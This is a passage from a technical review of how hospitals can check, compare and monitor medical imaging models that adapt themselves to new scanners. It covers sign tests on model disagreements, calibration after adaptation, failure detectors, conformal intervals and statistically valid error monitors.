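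The team tested the rule on 13 transfers, using four random sets of labelled images for each, which gave 52 decisions. Most sets had 12 images, but those for a nine-class task had 18. Choosing the model with the highest AUROC on the labelled images led to 13 harmful replacements. Comparing each candidate with the original reduced this to 9, raised mean AUROC from 0.827 to 0.839, and cut the largest loss from 0.343 to 0.184.

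Nine harmful decisions in 52 is still a high rate, partly because the rule relies on only 12 labelled cases. In one chest X-ray test, a model did better than the original on the labelled cases, but its AUROC on the test set was 0.617, compared with 0.788 for the original. The rule also judges models by the probability they assign to the true class, which can rise while AUROC falls. Gu and colleagues describe their thresholds as heuristic and note that the system uses the same labels for its search and its final choice.

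A strict rule can also reject good updates. In a separate experiment, the system had five labelled CT scans for adapting a public model that outlines the spleen. It used three to train candidates and two to choose among them. The best candidate gained only 0.028 in Dice on those two scans, less than the required 0.05, so the system kept the original. The rejected model was substantially better on the ten test scans.

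Labels may be more useful for training a model than for choosing among models adapted without labels. With 20 labelled images for each of the ten segmentation transfers, the system reached a mean Dice of 0.527 when it could use the labels only for choosing, and 0.774 when it could also fine-tune on them.

### What disagreement between the two models reveals

A net gain in accuracy can hide harmed patients, as noted earlier, but simple arithmetic limits how many there can be. Let b be the share of patients whose diagnosis changes from wrong to right, and c the share whose diagnosis changes from right to wrong. Then

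change in accuracy = b − c

If accuracy rises from 80 to 84 per cent, the adapted model is still wrong about 16 per cent of patients, including any it has harmed. So the share harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 16 per cent, and the share helped is 4 points higher.

In a two-class task, counting how often the models disagree removes this uncertainty. When they give different answers, one must be right and the other wrong, so the disagreement rate d equals b + c. With Δ for the change in accuracy,

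b = (d + Δ)/2 and c = (d − Δ)/2

If the original and updated models disagree on 10 per cent of patients and accuracy rises by 4 points, the update has corrected the prediction for 7 per cent of patients and made it wrong for 3 per cent.

With more than two classes, the two models can give different wrong answers, so b + c can be less than d. In the same example, the share harmed would then be between 0 and 3 per cent.

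Without labels, a site can measure the disagreement rate d between the original and updated models, but not the change in accuracy Δ. Accuracy cannot change by more than d, so if the models disagree on 1 per cent of patients, replacing the original can raise or lower accuracy by at most 1 percentage point.

### Label the disagreements first

Scans on which two models agree don't affect the difference in their accuracy, whatever the correct diagnosis is. If the models disagree on 20 of 200 scans, labelling those 20 gives the same difference as labelling all 200.

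If the models were equally accurate, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a coin. The sign test calculates how surprising the observed split would then be. With 20 disagreements, the probability that at least 15 favour the new model is

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 0.021

A split of 15 to 5 gives p = 0.041, after doubling to allow for an equally extreme result in the other direction. A split of 14 to 6 gives p = 0.115, so the new model needs at least 15 of the 20 for p to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

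If the two models disagree on 10 per cent of patients, a 15 to 5 split in favour of the updated model suggests that the update has raised accuracy by 5 points and harmed 2.5 per cent of patients. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the rise is 0.2 to 8.3 points, assuming the disagreement rate is known exactly.

Twenty disagreements are often too few to detect a useful update. If the update helps 7 per cent of patients and harms 3 per cent, it has only a 42 per cent chance of being right in 15 or more of the 20. Raising the chance of detecting the benefit to about 80 per cent takes roughly 50 labelled disagreements, and finding them would require about 500 unlabelled scans. A failed test is a reason to keep the original model for now, but it does not show that the update is useless.

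The benefit of MedAdaptAgent's comparison rule is also uncertain. Even if the rule prevented four harmful replacements and caused no new ones, the test would give p = 0.125. The 52 decisions came from only 13 transfers, so they were not independent.

The reader should not know which model gave which answer, and each patient should count only once. If there are too many disagreements to label, the site should label a random sample. It should also settle on one candidate before labelling. If a site tested ten candidates that were only as good as the original, each on a separate set of 20 disagreements, there would be about a 19 per cent chance that at least one would win 15 or more.

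The comparison shows which model is more accurate, but not whether either is good enough, because both may be wrong on cases where they agree. To estimate overall accuracy, the site must also label a random sample of those cases.

The sign test weights all errors equally. If the new model removes 15 false alarms but misses 5 cancers that the original found, it passes with p = 0.041, but a screening service might reasonably reject it. The site should therefore count missed disease and false alarms separately, and decide before labelling how many additional missed cases it would accept.

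## Judge whether an update helped a particular patient

A site that runs the original and adapted models on the same scan gets two outputs but has no reference for judging which is more accurate. A test on labelled cases measures the average gain, and sometimes the shares of patients helped and harmed, but it does not identify which patients the update will harm.

The two outputs do limit how much the update can have mattered. For outlines, the limit is easiest to state with intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. If O is the original outline, A the adapted one and T the unknown true one, then

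|IoU(A, T) − IoU(O, T)| ≤ 1 − IoU(A, O)

If the IoU between the two outlines is 0.98, the update cannot have changed the accuracy by more than 0.02, and the case may need no further checks. If the IoU is 0.60, the accuracy could have changed by as much as 0.40, and the site needs other evidence to tell whether it rose or fell.

### Confidence after an update that raised it

An updated model that is more confident than the original about a given scan is not necessarily right, particularly if the update was designed to raise confidence. *The Mean is the Mirage* (2026) treats low entropy (high confidence) on new scans as a sign of low error that requires no labels. This is more plausible when comparing scans under a fixed model, whose confident predictions may well come from easier scans.

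Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports it for CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions. The table gives averages over ten datasets of mostly everyday images for the original model and four of the adaptation methods.

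| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.84 | 5.70 |
| C-TPT | 57.37 | 6.61 |
| TPT | 57.80 | 11.30 |
| TPS | 56.86 | 21.16 |
| ECALP | 59.38 | 32.21 |

ECALP had the highest accuracy and the worst calibration. Average calibration error rose for every method Sheng and colleagues measured, though only slightly for C-TPT, which its developers designed to limit the problem. Sheng and colleagues also removed half the categories from the model's list and tested whether low confidence would identify images from the missing ones. In a hospital, a missing category would be a disease absent from the training data. AUROC on this test fell for all seven methods that adapt to one image at a time, from 0.662 to between 0.621 and 0.656.

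Adaptation can raise a model's confidence without changing its answer. In *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four methods on difficult photographs. Between 61 and 90 per cent of the images kept their original answer, so accuracy on them could not have changed, but average confidence on them rose by 9 to 30 percentage points. When an adapted prediction has lower entropy than the original model's, the team's correction divides its raw scores by the smallest number that restores the original entropy.

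With two classes, entropy depends only on the probability of the leading class, so the corrected confidence is the lower of the two models' confidences. Suppose the original model gives "healthy" a probability of 0.70 and the adapted model gives "tumour" 0.95. The correction keeps "tumour" as the answer but lowers its probability to 0.70. This removes the confidence that the update added, but it doesn't show which answer is right. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) cautions that calibration methods developed on everyday images may not work as well on medical ones.

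The damage can grow over a series of updates. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that Tent tripled calibration error on noisy photographs and that the error kept rising as updates continued. Adapted models can also be underconfident. In *MIRA* (2026), Kim, Jang and colleagues used Tent on foggy photographs and found that one network's confidence stayed above its accuracy, while another's stayed below its own.

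The medical evidence is more mixed. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 adaptation methods and an unadapted control in 2,958 runs on slides of lymph nodes and bowel tissue. Most methods, including Tent, barely changed average calibration error. T3A, which builds new class templates from confident test images, raised it by 0.199 and lowered AUROC by 0.134. These averages could hide changes in opposite directions. In three of the five networks, adaptation changed only a small part of the model, so the results may not apply to larger updates.

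In 54 runs, calibration error rose by more than 0.05 while AUROC changed by less than 0.02. Of these, 51 used T3A or LAME, which encourages similar images to receive similar labels. Neither method changed the heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced a prediction, so a pathologist comparing the maps before and after adaptation would have seen no difference. CoTTA changed the heat maps considerably, but on average changed AUROC and calibration very little.

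Some adaptation methods for segmentation produce better calibrated outputs than others. *Exploiting Intermediate Reconstructions in Optical Coherence Tomography for Test-Time Adaption* (2026) reports calibration errors of about 0.007 on Cirrus retinal scans and 0.003 on Topcon scans, compared with 0.013 and 0.005 for a baseline method. But confidence can be a poor guide to an outline's quality even without adaptation. In *Beyond Ground Truth* (2026), a confidence-based score for a dental segmentation model had a correlation of −0.14 with Dice, so outlines with higher scores were, if anything, slightly worse.

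### Use the outline to teach another model

Reverse classification accuracy estimates the Dice score of a single outline by testing how useful it is as a training example. Cosarinsky, Billot and colleagues (2025), in *ConfIC-RCA*, describe the procedure:

1. Treat the new scan and its predicted outline as if an expert had drawn the outline.
2. Use this one example to teach a second model to outline the same structure.
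3. Run the second model on reference scans that have expert outlines, and calculate its Dice score on each.
4. Take the highest of these scores as the estimate for the original outline.

The second model should do well on at least some of the reference scans if the outline is good, and badly on all of them if it is poor. The older version aligns images geometrically and takes about a minute per image. Cosarinsky and colleagues replaced this step with models that can learn a task from one example without further training, which cut the time to 0.37 or 0.70 seconds. They also chose the reference scans most similar to the new one, and found that eight were enough. On cell nuclei, the older version failed completely, while one of the new versions produced estimates that correlated with true Dice at about 0.76.

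The team tested the method on outlines from a small network saved at different stages of training. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, warn that testing on artificial failures like these can give weight to errors that would never occur in practice. An adapted model may also make errors that neither a half-trained network nor the original model makes.

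A change of scanner creates another difficulty, because the second model learns from a new-scanner image and is then tested on old-scanner ones. It may do badly even if the outline was perfect. Comparing the estimates for the original and adapted outlines should cancel part of this penalty, since both start from the same scan. But if each estimate has an error with standard deviation s, and the two errors have a correlation of r, the error of the difference has a standard deviation of

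s√(2(1 − r))

With s = 0.08 and r = 0.5, this is 0.08, so an estimated gain of 0.03 would be weak evidence of which outline is better.

### Failure detectors tested on unseen scanners

Zenk and colleagues compared methods for detecting poor outlines, including on heart MRI. They trained their heart models on scans from one vendor and tested them on 60 images from that vendor and 390 from three others. To score each method, they rejected the scans it rated lowest, measured the average error on the rest, and averaged the result over all possible cut-offs.

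The best detector overall was also one of the simplest. It runs five networks trained from different random starting points and averages the Dice between every pair of their outlines. Low agreement suggests a poor outline. On kidney tumours and COVID-19 lesions, this reduced the average error by more than 0.1 compared with using one network's average entropy, partly because the five networks together also segment more accurately than one. On the heart scans, average entropy did clearly better than a random ranking, so confidence from an unadapted model can still be useful on new scanners.

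Another detector is a network trained to predict Dice directly from a scan and its outline. It often came third, behind two detectors based on agreement between outlines, but did much worse on COVID-19 lesions and on prostates, where it had only 26 training cases. It is trained on the mistakes of a particular segmentation model, so it may miss new kinds of mistakes that an update introduces.

Agreement is misleading when all the networks make the same mistake. In one scan, the five networks agreed on a kidney that the patient did not have. Adapting all five with the same signal could also make them more alike without making them more accurate. Zenk and colleagues did not test adapted models.

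In the same study, a method for recognising unfamiliar scans also did poorly at detecting bad outlines. At a new hospital every scan is unfamiliar in some sense, but the model may outline most of them well.

### Check volume and shape

*Beyond Ground Truth* scores dental outlines by their area, the number of connected pieces and the sharpness of the image at their edges. The paper claims that this reliably identifies faulty outlines, but tests it on only one dataset. Zenk and colleagues tested a similar combination of simple features, including the outline's size, its number of pieces, and the model's confidence inside it, outside it and at its edge. These features matched or outperformed a much larger set, but failed badly on the prostate scans.

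They also trained an autoencoder on correct outlines and used its loss to measure how unusual a new outline was. This method's rank among the detectors varied greatly between datasets. Such checks can catch an outline that shows a liver in three pieces or a heart chamber of impossible size. They are much less useful for tumours, which have no normal size or shape, and, like size and shape priors, they work less well after surgery. If the adaptation method used a size or shape prior, the adapted outline will tend to pass a check based on the same prior.

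### Change the scan slightly and compare the outputs

Another check is to run each model on several altered copies of the scan. If a small rotation or change of brightness removes part of an outline, that part is worth checking more closely. Kim and colleagues' method, MIRA, alters the network's final layer instead of the image. It adds random noise to that layer's weights many times, then applies the InfoMax formula to the resulting predictions for one scan, subtracting their average entropy from the entropy of the average prediction.

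Suppose two altered versions of the model give tumour probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The average prediction is 0.50, with an entropy of 0.69, while each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.20. The difference of 0.49 shows that a small change to the model's weights changes its answer. If both versions had given 0.50, the difference would be zero, because the model would be uncertain but stable. Kim and colleagues point out that a stable prediction can still be wrong.

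Altered copies can mislead a model. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, averaged predictions over 50 altered copies of each image. Accuracy fell in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, by as much as 31.6 percentage points. The images were 28 pixels wide, so even a small rotation changed many pixels, and the networks had trained on unaltered images. But the same kind of averaging improved Huang's heart outlines, as described earlier. A site should first check on labelled scans that the alterations leave correct outputs mostly unchanged.

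### Compare MRI sequences

An MRI examination usually includes several sequences, or types of image, that show the same anatomy with different contrast. VISTA, the brain tumour method by Deng and colleagues, tests whether a prediction depends too heavily on one way of combining them. It runs the model on three versions of each examination:

- the original sequences
- a version in which two sequences exchange their broad brightness patterns, while edges stay in place
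- a version in which two sequences exchange small regions where the model was least certain.

At each point, VISTA calculates the variance of the three tumour probabilities. It uses the original prediction as a pseudo-label only if the variance is at most 0.05 and the original probability is at least 0.95 or at most 0.05. Probabilities of 0.97, 0.90 and 0.60 have a variance of about 0.03 and pass. If the third were 0.30 instead, the variance would be about 0.09, and VISTA would leave the point out of the update.

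This filter made only a small difference. On the children's scans, mean Dice was 0.414 without it and 0.420 with it, a gap smaller than the variation of about 0.01 between repeated runs. Deng and colleagues report average scores for each group of patients, which do not show whether high variance identifies the patients an update harms.

A site could still map the variance for one patient and see whether it is concentrated where the original and adapted outlines differ. High variance there would be a reason to review the area, but it would not prove an error, because some tumour tissue shows up mainly on one sequence and exchanging sequences can change a correct prediction. VISTA also assumes the sequences are well aligned. If the patient moved between them, the exchange could put healthy tissue where the tumour should be.

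### What conformal prediction can guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a quality estimate into an interval that contains the true score at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent. It needs a set of labelled calibration cases. Cosarinsky and colleagues combine it with reverse classification accuracy as follows:

1. For each calibration case, collect the Dice scores of the second model on the reference scans, and take their 30th and 90th percentiles as a rough interval.
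2. Measure how far the true Dice lies outside this interval, with a negative value if it lies inside.
3. Sort these distances and choose the one at rank 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration cases.
4. For a new patient, widen the rough interval by this distance at both ends.

With 100 calibration cases, the third step uses the 91st smallest distance. If that distance is 0.05 and the new patient's rough interval runs from 0.62 to 0.80, the final interval runs from 0.57 to 0.85.

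The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new patient to be exchangeable, which in practice means they come from the same mix of patients and scanners and are processed the same way. Cosarinsky and colleagues tested three versions on ten datasets with a target of 90 per cent coverage. Coverage fell short in 11 of the 30 results, with a low of 82.0 per cent. They attribute this to differences between the calibration and test cases, since coverage reached 90 per cent in controlled experiments where both came from the same distribution. They warn that coverage can also fall when scanners change.

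An update can break the guarantee too, depending on how the site adapts.

| Situation | Does the guarantee hold? |
|---|---|
| Calibration cases from the old scanner, new patient on the new one | No |
| Fixed updated model, with fresh calibration cases from the new scanner | Yes |
| Model reset after every patient, with calibration cases from the new scanner adapted in the same way | Yes |
| Model that continues to change after calibration | No |

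Resetting preserves the guarantee because every patient goes through the same procedure, even though the resulting weights differ. The calibration cases in the second row must be scans that the update didn't use, because the model may work better on the scans used to update it than on later ones.

A site can also apply the method directly to the change in Dice. With 20 labelled patients from the new scanner, at least 90 per cent of future patients should have a change no worse than the second-worst in the sample. This rate is also an average over repeated samples of 20, so the rate for a particular sample can be lower. If the second-worst change was a loss of 0.12, the limit is 0.12 for every patient, and the guarantee would still hold even if all the patients who lost more had small lesions.

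### Image the same patient or slide on several scanners

Repeat imaging provides much stronger evidence because the anatomy stays the same. If a patient has scans from the old and new scanners taken close together, the site can run the original model on the old scan, where its validation applies, and compare that outline with the ones the original and adapted models produce for the new scan. If the adapted model's outline is the closer match, the update has probably removed an effect of the scanner.

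As with Ryu and colleagues' slides, agreement between scanners doesn't show that the results are correct. The lung-cancer study described earlier avoids this problem because laboratory tests supplied the correct answers.

A phantom, an artificial object made for test scans, can also provide known answers. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) reports scans of one body-shaped phantom on several CT machines and measures how well models classify four types of liver tissue. Researchers can scan a phantom many times without risk to a patient, but the results may not apply to a real patient, whose disease may look different.

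### Truth that arrives later

Surgery, biopsy or follow-up scans may eventually show which output was right. This can take months, and the patients who get a biopsy are often those whose result looked suspicious.

Suppose an update changes the results of 100 patients, 50 from clear to suspicious and 50 from suspicious to clear. The hospital biopsies only the first 50 and finds 20 cancers, so the update seems to have gained 20 diagnoses. The other 30 biopsies were unnecessary. If 15 of the 50 patients changed to clear also have cancer, the net gain is only 5, but nobody will know about those 15 until symptoms or a later scan reveal the disease.

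To reduce this bias, the site can follow up all patients whose result changed, or a random sample of them, regardless of which model flagged them as suspicious. It must save both models' outputs on the day of the scan. When the models' outlines differ, a biopsy can confirm the tissue only where the needle went. A follow-up scan can show whether the area where they differ grew, but treatment in the meantime may have shrunk it.

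### A lesion shrinks from 12 to 7 millilitres

Suppose the original model marks 12 ml as brain tumour on a scan from a new MRI scanner, and the adapted model marks 7 ml, all of it inside the original outline. The IoU between the two outlines is 7/12 = 0.58, so the update may have made a large difference, but we can't tell from this whether the outline got better or worse. The 5 ml removed could be healthy tissue that the original model wrongly included or tumour that the adapted model missed.

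To keep the calculation simple, assume that the 7 ml is all tumour and that there is none outside the original outline. If f is the amount of tumour in the disputed 5 ml, the Dice scores are

original = 2(7 + f)/(19 + f) and adapted = 14/(14 + f)

The two outlines have equal Dice scores when f is about 2.2 ml, so by Dice the adapted outline is better if less than 43 per cent of the disputed tissue is tumour. But missing tumour may be worse than including healthy tissue. If the treating team considers each missed millilitre of tumour four times as harmful as each extra millilitre of healthy tissue, the adapted outline is better only when f is below 1 ml, or 20 per cent of the disputed tissue.

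Higher confidence would not help to show whether the update improved the segmentation. Zenk and colleagues note that models are often uncertain near an object's edge, so larger objects tend to have more uncertainty. Shrinking a sphere from 12 to 7 ml reduces its surface by 30 per cent, and the uncertain zone would shrink with it even if the update had removed real tumour. Total volume doesn't help either, because both sizes are plausible.

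| Evidence | Suggests that false tissue was removed | Suggests that tumour was lost |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the 5 ml | A separate patch that follows a scanner artefact | A continuous part of the tumour |
| Recent scan on the old scanner | About 7 ml, with no treatment or growth to explain the difference | About 12 ml, with no treatment since |
| Other MRI sequences | Abnormal only where one sequence has an artefact | Abnormal where this type of tumour should be visible |
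| Five versions of the original model | They disagree about the 5 ml | They agree about it |
| Reverse classification accuracy | Much higher for the adapted outline | Much higher for the original |

The recent scan on the old scanner is the best of these if a reader has checked its outline. The last two rows are the weakest, because several models can share an error and the Dice estimates are imprecise. On the other sequences, swelling around the tumour can look abnormal even when the hospital's labelling rule excludes it from the outline.

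If the evidence conflicts and the difference would not affect care, the site should keep the original model's output, because that is the model it validated. If a radiologist will review the outline anyway, the software can show both versions and highlight where they differ. If the difference could change treatment, for example because the hospital treats tumours above 10 ml differently, a reader should review the case before anyone uses either volume.

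### The reader's time and independence

Referral is only useful if the checks select the right patients. Suppose an update harms 100 of every 1,000 patients, and a check flags 80 per cent of them along with 20 per cent of the others. Readers receive 260 cases, of which 80 involve harm, and the check misses the other 20 harmed patients. At three minutes per case, review takes 13 hours. A stricter cut-off for flagging would save time but miss more of the harmed patients.

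Readers may also defer to the system. If they correct 70 per cent of the 80 harmful outputs, they help 56 patients, and 44 of the original 100 still receive a worse result. Cosarinsky and colleagues call for studies with human readers to establish how useful their method is in practice. Until a site has measured how often its readers correct harmful outputs, it should not count a referral as a corrected error.

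The software can label the outlines A and B in random order and hide both models' confidence, so that the reader is less likely to defer to either model. For the most important cases, the reader can outline the disputed area before seeing either model's outline. This takes longer, so it suits only a small number of referrals.

The same precaution matters when readers' corrections become training labels. *EviATTA* (2026) argues that self-generated signals become unreliable under shift, and asks experts for a limited number of labels during adaptation. In the tumour example, two readers correcting the same scan might produce different labels. One who starts from the 7 ml outline might extend it to 9 ml, while one who starts from the 12 ml outline might trim it to 11 ml. The 9 ml label would favour the adapted model, and the 11 ml label would favour the original.

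## Monitor a model that keeps changing and restore an earlier version

An acceptance test covers only the version of the model that the site tested. If the model keeps updating, the version in use a month later may behave differently. The site therefore needs a monitor that can detect a rise in errors and a way to undo the updates that caused it.

Few products come with such a monitor. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, hospitals often rely on informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm, which may not detect problems promptly.

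### An alarm that stays valid at every look

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed a monitor for models that update themselves on unlabelled data. The condition it tests, at every step t, is

(1/t) Σ R_k(p_k) ≤ R₀(p₀) + ε

where p₀ is the original model, R₀ is its error rate on source data, p_k is the model after its k-th update, and R_k is the error rate on the images at that step. The tolerance ε is the rise in error that the site will accept. The monitor works as follows:

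1. Before use, measure the original model's error on labelled source cases, and calculate an upper limit U for its true error rate.
2. After each update, calculate a lower limit L_t for the average error of the adapted models so far.
3. Raise an alarm if L_t is above U + ε.

For the second step, Schirmer and colleagues use a confidence sequence, a series of limits that all hold at the same time with a chosen probability. The limits are wide at first and narrow as cases accumulate. Ordinary confidence limits are unsuitable because they allow for only one look at the data. If a site tested a separate sample every week with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93 per cent. In the experiments, the confidence sequence kept the total chance of a false alarm to at most 20 per cent, however long the monitor ran. This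 guarantee assumes that the cases are independent.

### A lower bound on errors nobody can see

Without labels, the monitor cannot count wrong predictions, so it counts uncertain ones. It defines uncertainty as 1 minus the probability of the leading class, and flags an image when its uncertainty is above a threshold λ. For classification error, the following always holds:

error = F − C + M

Here F is the share of images flagged, C is the share flagged although the prediction was correct, and M is the share not flagged although the prediction was wrong. Only F is visible at the new site. The method therefore assumes that, on average since adaptation began,

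C ≤ C₀ + M

where C₀ is the share of source cases flagged although correct. In words, false flags may increase at the new site only by as much as the errors that escape flagging. It follows that

error ≥ F − C₀

For losses that can take values between 0 and 1, such as the squared error of the probabilities, the method multiplies this bound by τ, the threshold above which a loss counts as high. This weakens the bound unless τ is close to 1.

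Suppose the model gave a correct prediction but still flagged it in 8 per cent of source cases, and now flags 30 per cent of new cases. Its error rate on the new cases is then at least 22 per cent. If the upper limit on source error is 12 per cent and the tolerance is 5 points, the alarm sounds once the lower confidence limit on the new error rate passes 17 per cent.

The number of labelled source cases affects how soon that happens. The usual margin for a rate measured on n cases, with a probability α of being too low, is

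√(ln(1/α) / 2n)

With 1,000 cases and α = 0.025, this margin is 4.3 points, so an observed source error of 7.7 per cent gives the upper limit of 12 per cent. The method must also add a similar margin to the 8 per cent of false flags, which raises that figure to 12.3 per cent and lowers the bound from 22 to 17.7 per cent. That leaves only 0.7 points for sampling error in the new scans, so the site could need thousands of scans before the alarm sounds. An exact binomial limit would raise the 8 per cent only to about 9.9 per cent, leaving 3.1 points.

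The assumption can also fail. Suppose a noisier scanner lowers the model's confidence on scans it still gets right, so that 20 per cent of all scans are flagged wrongly and 2 per cent are misread without being flagged. If 30 per cent are flagged in total, the true error is 30 − 20 + 2 = 12 per cent, but the method estimates at least 22 per cent and eventually raises a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking the assumption requires labels from the new site.

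### Why the threshold has to move with the model

Many adaptation methods lower uncertainty by design, so a fixed threshold can miss the worst failures. Suppose the monitor flags scans with an uncertainty above 0.30, and the model collapses and calls every scan healthy with a probability of 0.99. Each scan then has an uncertainty of 0.01, so the monitor flags none. The bound is 0 − 8 = −8 per cent, so the monitor raises no alarm even though the model misses every ill patient.

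Schirmer and colleagues therefore run each adapted model on the labelled source cases again and choose the new threshold with the highest F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of errors flagged, FP the number of correct predictions flagged, and FN the number of errors missed. If half the source cases are ill, the collapsed model is wrong on half of all source cases. If its uncertainty doesn't help identify which half, flagging every case gives the highest F1, 0.67. The threshold then drops below 0.01, so the monitor flags every new scan and the alarm sounds.

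The site therefore has to keep labelled source cases, which test-time adaptation does not otherwise require. Schirmer and colleagues used 1,000 cases and report that 100 gave almost the same limits. By the formula above, however, going from 1,000 cases to 100 should have roughly tripled the margin on the source error.

In screening, a model's overall error rate could stay low after it collapses to giving every patient the same result, even when every prediction is checked against the correct diagnosis. If 1 per cent of patients have the disease, a model that calls everyone healthy is wrong for only 1 per cent of patients, so the service has to separately monitor the proportion of patients with the disease whom the model misses.

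### Tests on photographs, portraits and satellite images

Schirmer and colleagues monitored Tent, SAR, CoTTA and a fourth method, SHOT. Their experiments used only non-medical images: everyday photographs with added noise, American school portraits from different decades, and satellite images from different years.

| Test images | Error above the limit? | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs without added noise | No | No |
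| Photographs with severe noise | Yes, immediately | Yes, in under 25 batches |
| School portraits | Yes | Yes |
| Satellite images | Rose, but stayed below it | No |

With 32 photographs per batch, the alarm sounded before the model had processed 800 photographs. A clinic that does 40 scans a day would take up to 20 days to collect that many, and severe noise is an easy change to detect.

The team also made Tent collapse with a very large step size. With a tolerance of 20 points, the alarm sounded shortly after the error passed the limit. The monitor worked less well with methods that adapt only a network's last layer, such as T3A. For these methods, uncertainty no longer separated right from wrong predictions well enough, and the alarm failed under severe noise. Measuring each image's distance from the nearest class template gave a tighter bound.

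The assumption held at most steps for adapted models, but it failed throughout for the original model under severe noise, because a model that doesn't update keeps its old threshold. A site that also runs the original model should therefore not rely on this monitor to judge it.

Schirmer and colleagues' monitor performed less well in a later comparison. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) monitored a fixed classifier while gradually adding noise to small photographs. The classifier's average error passed the limit at step 600, but Schirmer and colleagues' monitor never raised an alarm. A monitor that used one labelled image per step raised an alarm at about step 800.

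Zhang and colleagues' own method combines that labelled image with 15 unlabelled ones. A second model supplies provisional labels for all of them, and the true labels correct its bias:

estimated error = provisional error on unlabelled images + (true error − provisional error on labelled images)

If these three rates are 6, 14 and 5 per cent, the estimate is 15 per cent. The alarm sounded at about step 760, so the extra images saved roughly 40 labels out of 800.

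All these monitors average the error since the start, which delays the alarm when a model fails after a long good period. If the error rate is 8 per cent for 1,000 scans and then jumps to 30 per cent, the average takes another 692 scans to reach 17 per cent, even if the site knows every correct answer. Restarting the monitor regularly shortens this delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

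### Let the evidence control the size of the update

A monitor can also limit adaptation before any alarm. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, do this with an imaginary bet that the model's entropies have changed. For each new image, u is the share of source images with an entropy no higher than the new one's. Without a shift, u averages 0.5. The bet starts with a wealth S of 1, which changes after each image:

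S ← S × [1 + b(u − 0.5)]

The stake b lies between −2 and 2 and depends only on earlier images. If b is 1 and u is 0.9, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.4, and nine such images in a row raise it from 1 to 20.7. If nothing has changed, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

The stake also sets how far the model should move. The method calculates a target rank for the image's entropy,

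u′ = bu²/2 + (1 − b/2)u

and updates the normalisation layers to bring the entropy closer to the source value at that rank. In the example, u′ is 0.855, so the update moves the entropy from the 90th percentile of the source images towards the 85.5th. When the evidence for a shift is weak, b is close to zero, the target equals the current entropy, and the model hardly changes. Tent, in contrast, keeps lowering entropy even when the images are the same as before.

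On severely corrupted photographs, the method raised a transformer's accuracy from 51.65 to 67.36 per cent. EATA, the best of the four rival methods, reached 64.14 per cent. With a convolutional network, the method beat EATA by only 0.27 percentage points. On unaltered photographs, it changed the model's weights and calibration very little. Bar and colleagues suggest also using the wealth to decide when to reset a model. They did not test the method on medical images.

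They acknowledge that a change in the mix of classes can trigger needless adaptation. In a hospital, a month with a larger share of difficult cases would raise the entropy of the model's predictions, and the update would then make the model more confident about patients who are in fact hard to diagnose. Schirmer and colleagues add that a change in entropy may not affect accuracy.

### Why the original model should keep running

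Adaptation can mask a lasting change in the data from a monitor that tracks the model's errors. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied this in forecasting models that correct themselves as the true values become known. After a lasting change, the adapted model's errors soon returned to normal, while the frozen model's errors stayed high and still showed the change. However, with feedback that would be available in practice, the adapted model did worse than the frozen one in 29 of 30 comparisons.

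The study also simulated a betting monitor when there was no harmful change to detect. The monitor raised a false alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each forecast had fresh data, but in 58 or 59 when consecutive forecasts shared most of their data. Slices and follow-up scans from one patient overlap in a similar way, so they are not independent, and the monitor should count each patient only once.

Running both models lets a site compare them, as in the table below. The interpretations are starting points for an investigation, not diagnoses.

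| Original model's outputs | Adapted model's outputs | First explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | No visible change, though both models may share errors |
| Changed | Stable | The scans or patients changed, and adaptation corrected or hid the effect |
| Stable | Changed | The updates have drifted |
| Changed | Changed | A change too large for adaptation to absorb, or a fault before either model |

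### What hospitals monitor now

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff receive alerts about new scanner models and unusual scan settings, and check weekly counts against control charts, which mark the normal range of variation.

These checks found faults that no measure of confidence would have revealed. The weekly count for one algorithm fell to zero because an MRI series had been renamed and its scans no longer reached the algorithm. For three segmentation algorithms, the hospital also keeps the outlines that staff have corrected and compares them with the original outputs to find which scan settings go with poor results.

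Other medical monitors check one patient's result at a time. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* proposes an ensemble that assesses a brain haemorrhage detector's output on each scan, to help doctors decide how much to trust it. Such a tool could flag a doubtful result the same day, but detecting a gradual rise in errors requires combining many cases.

### How many cases a small site needs

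Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, gives a formula for how long a monitor takes to detect a rise in error. When every case has a label, the delay is approximately

ln A / [r ln(r/τ) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − τ))]

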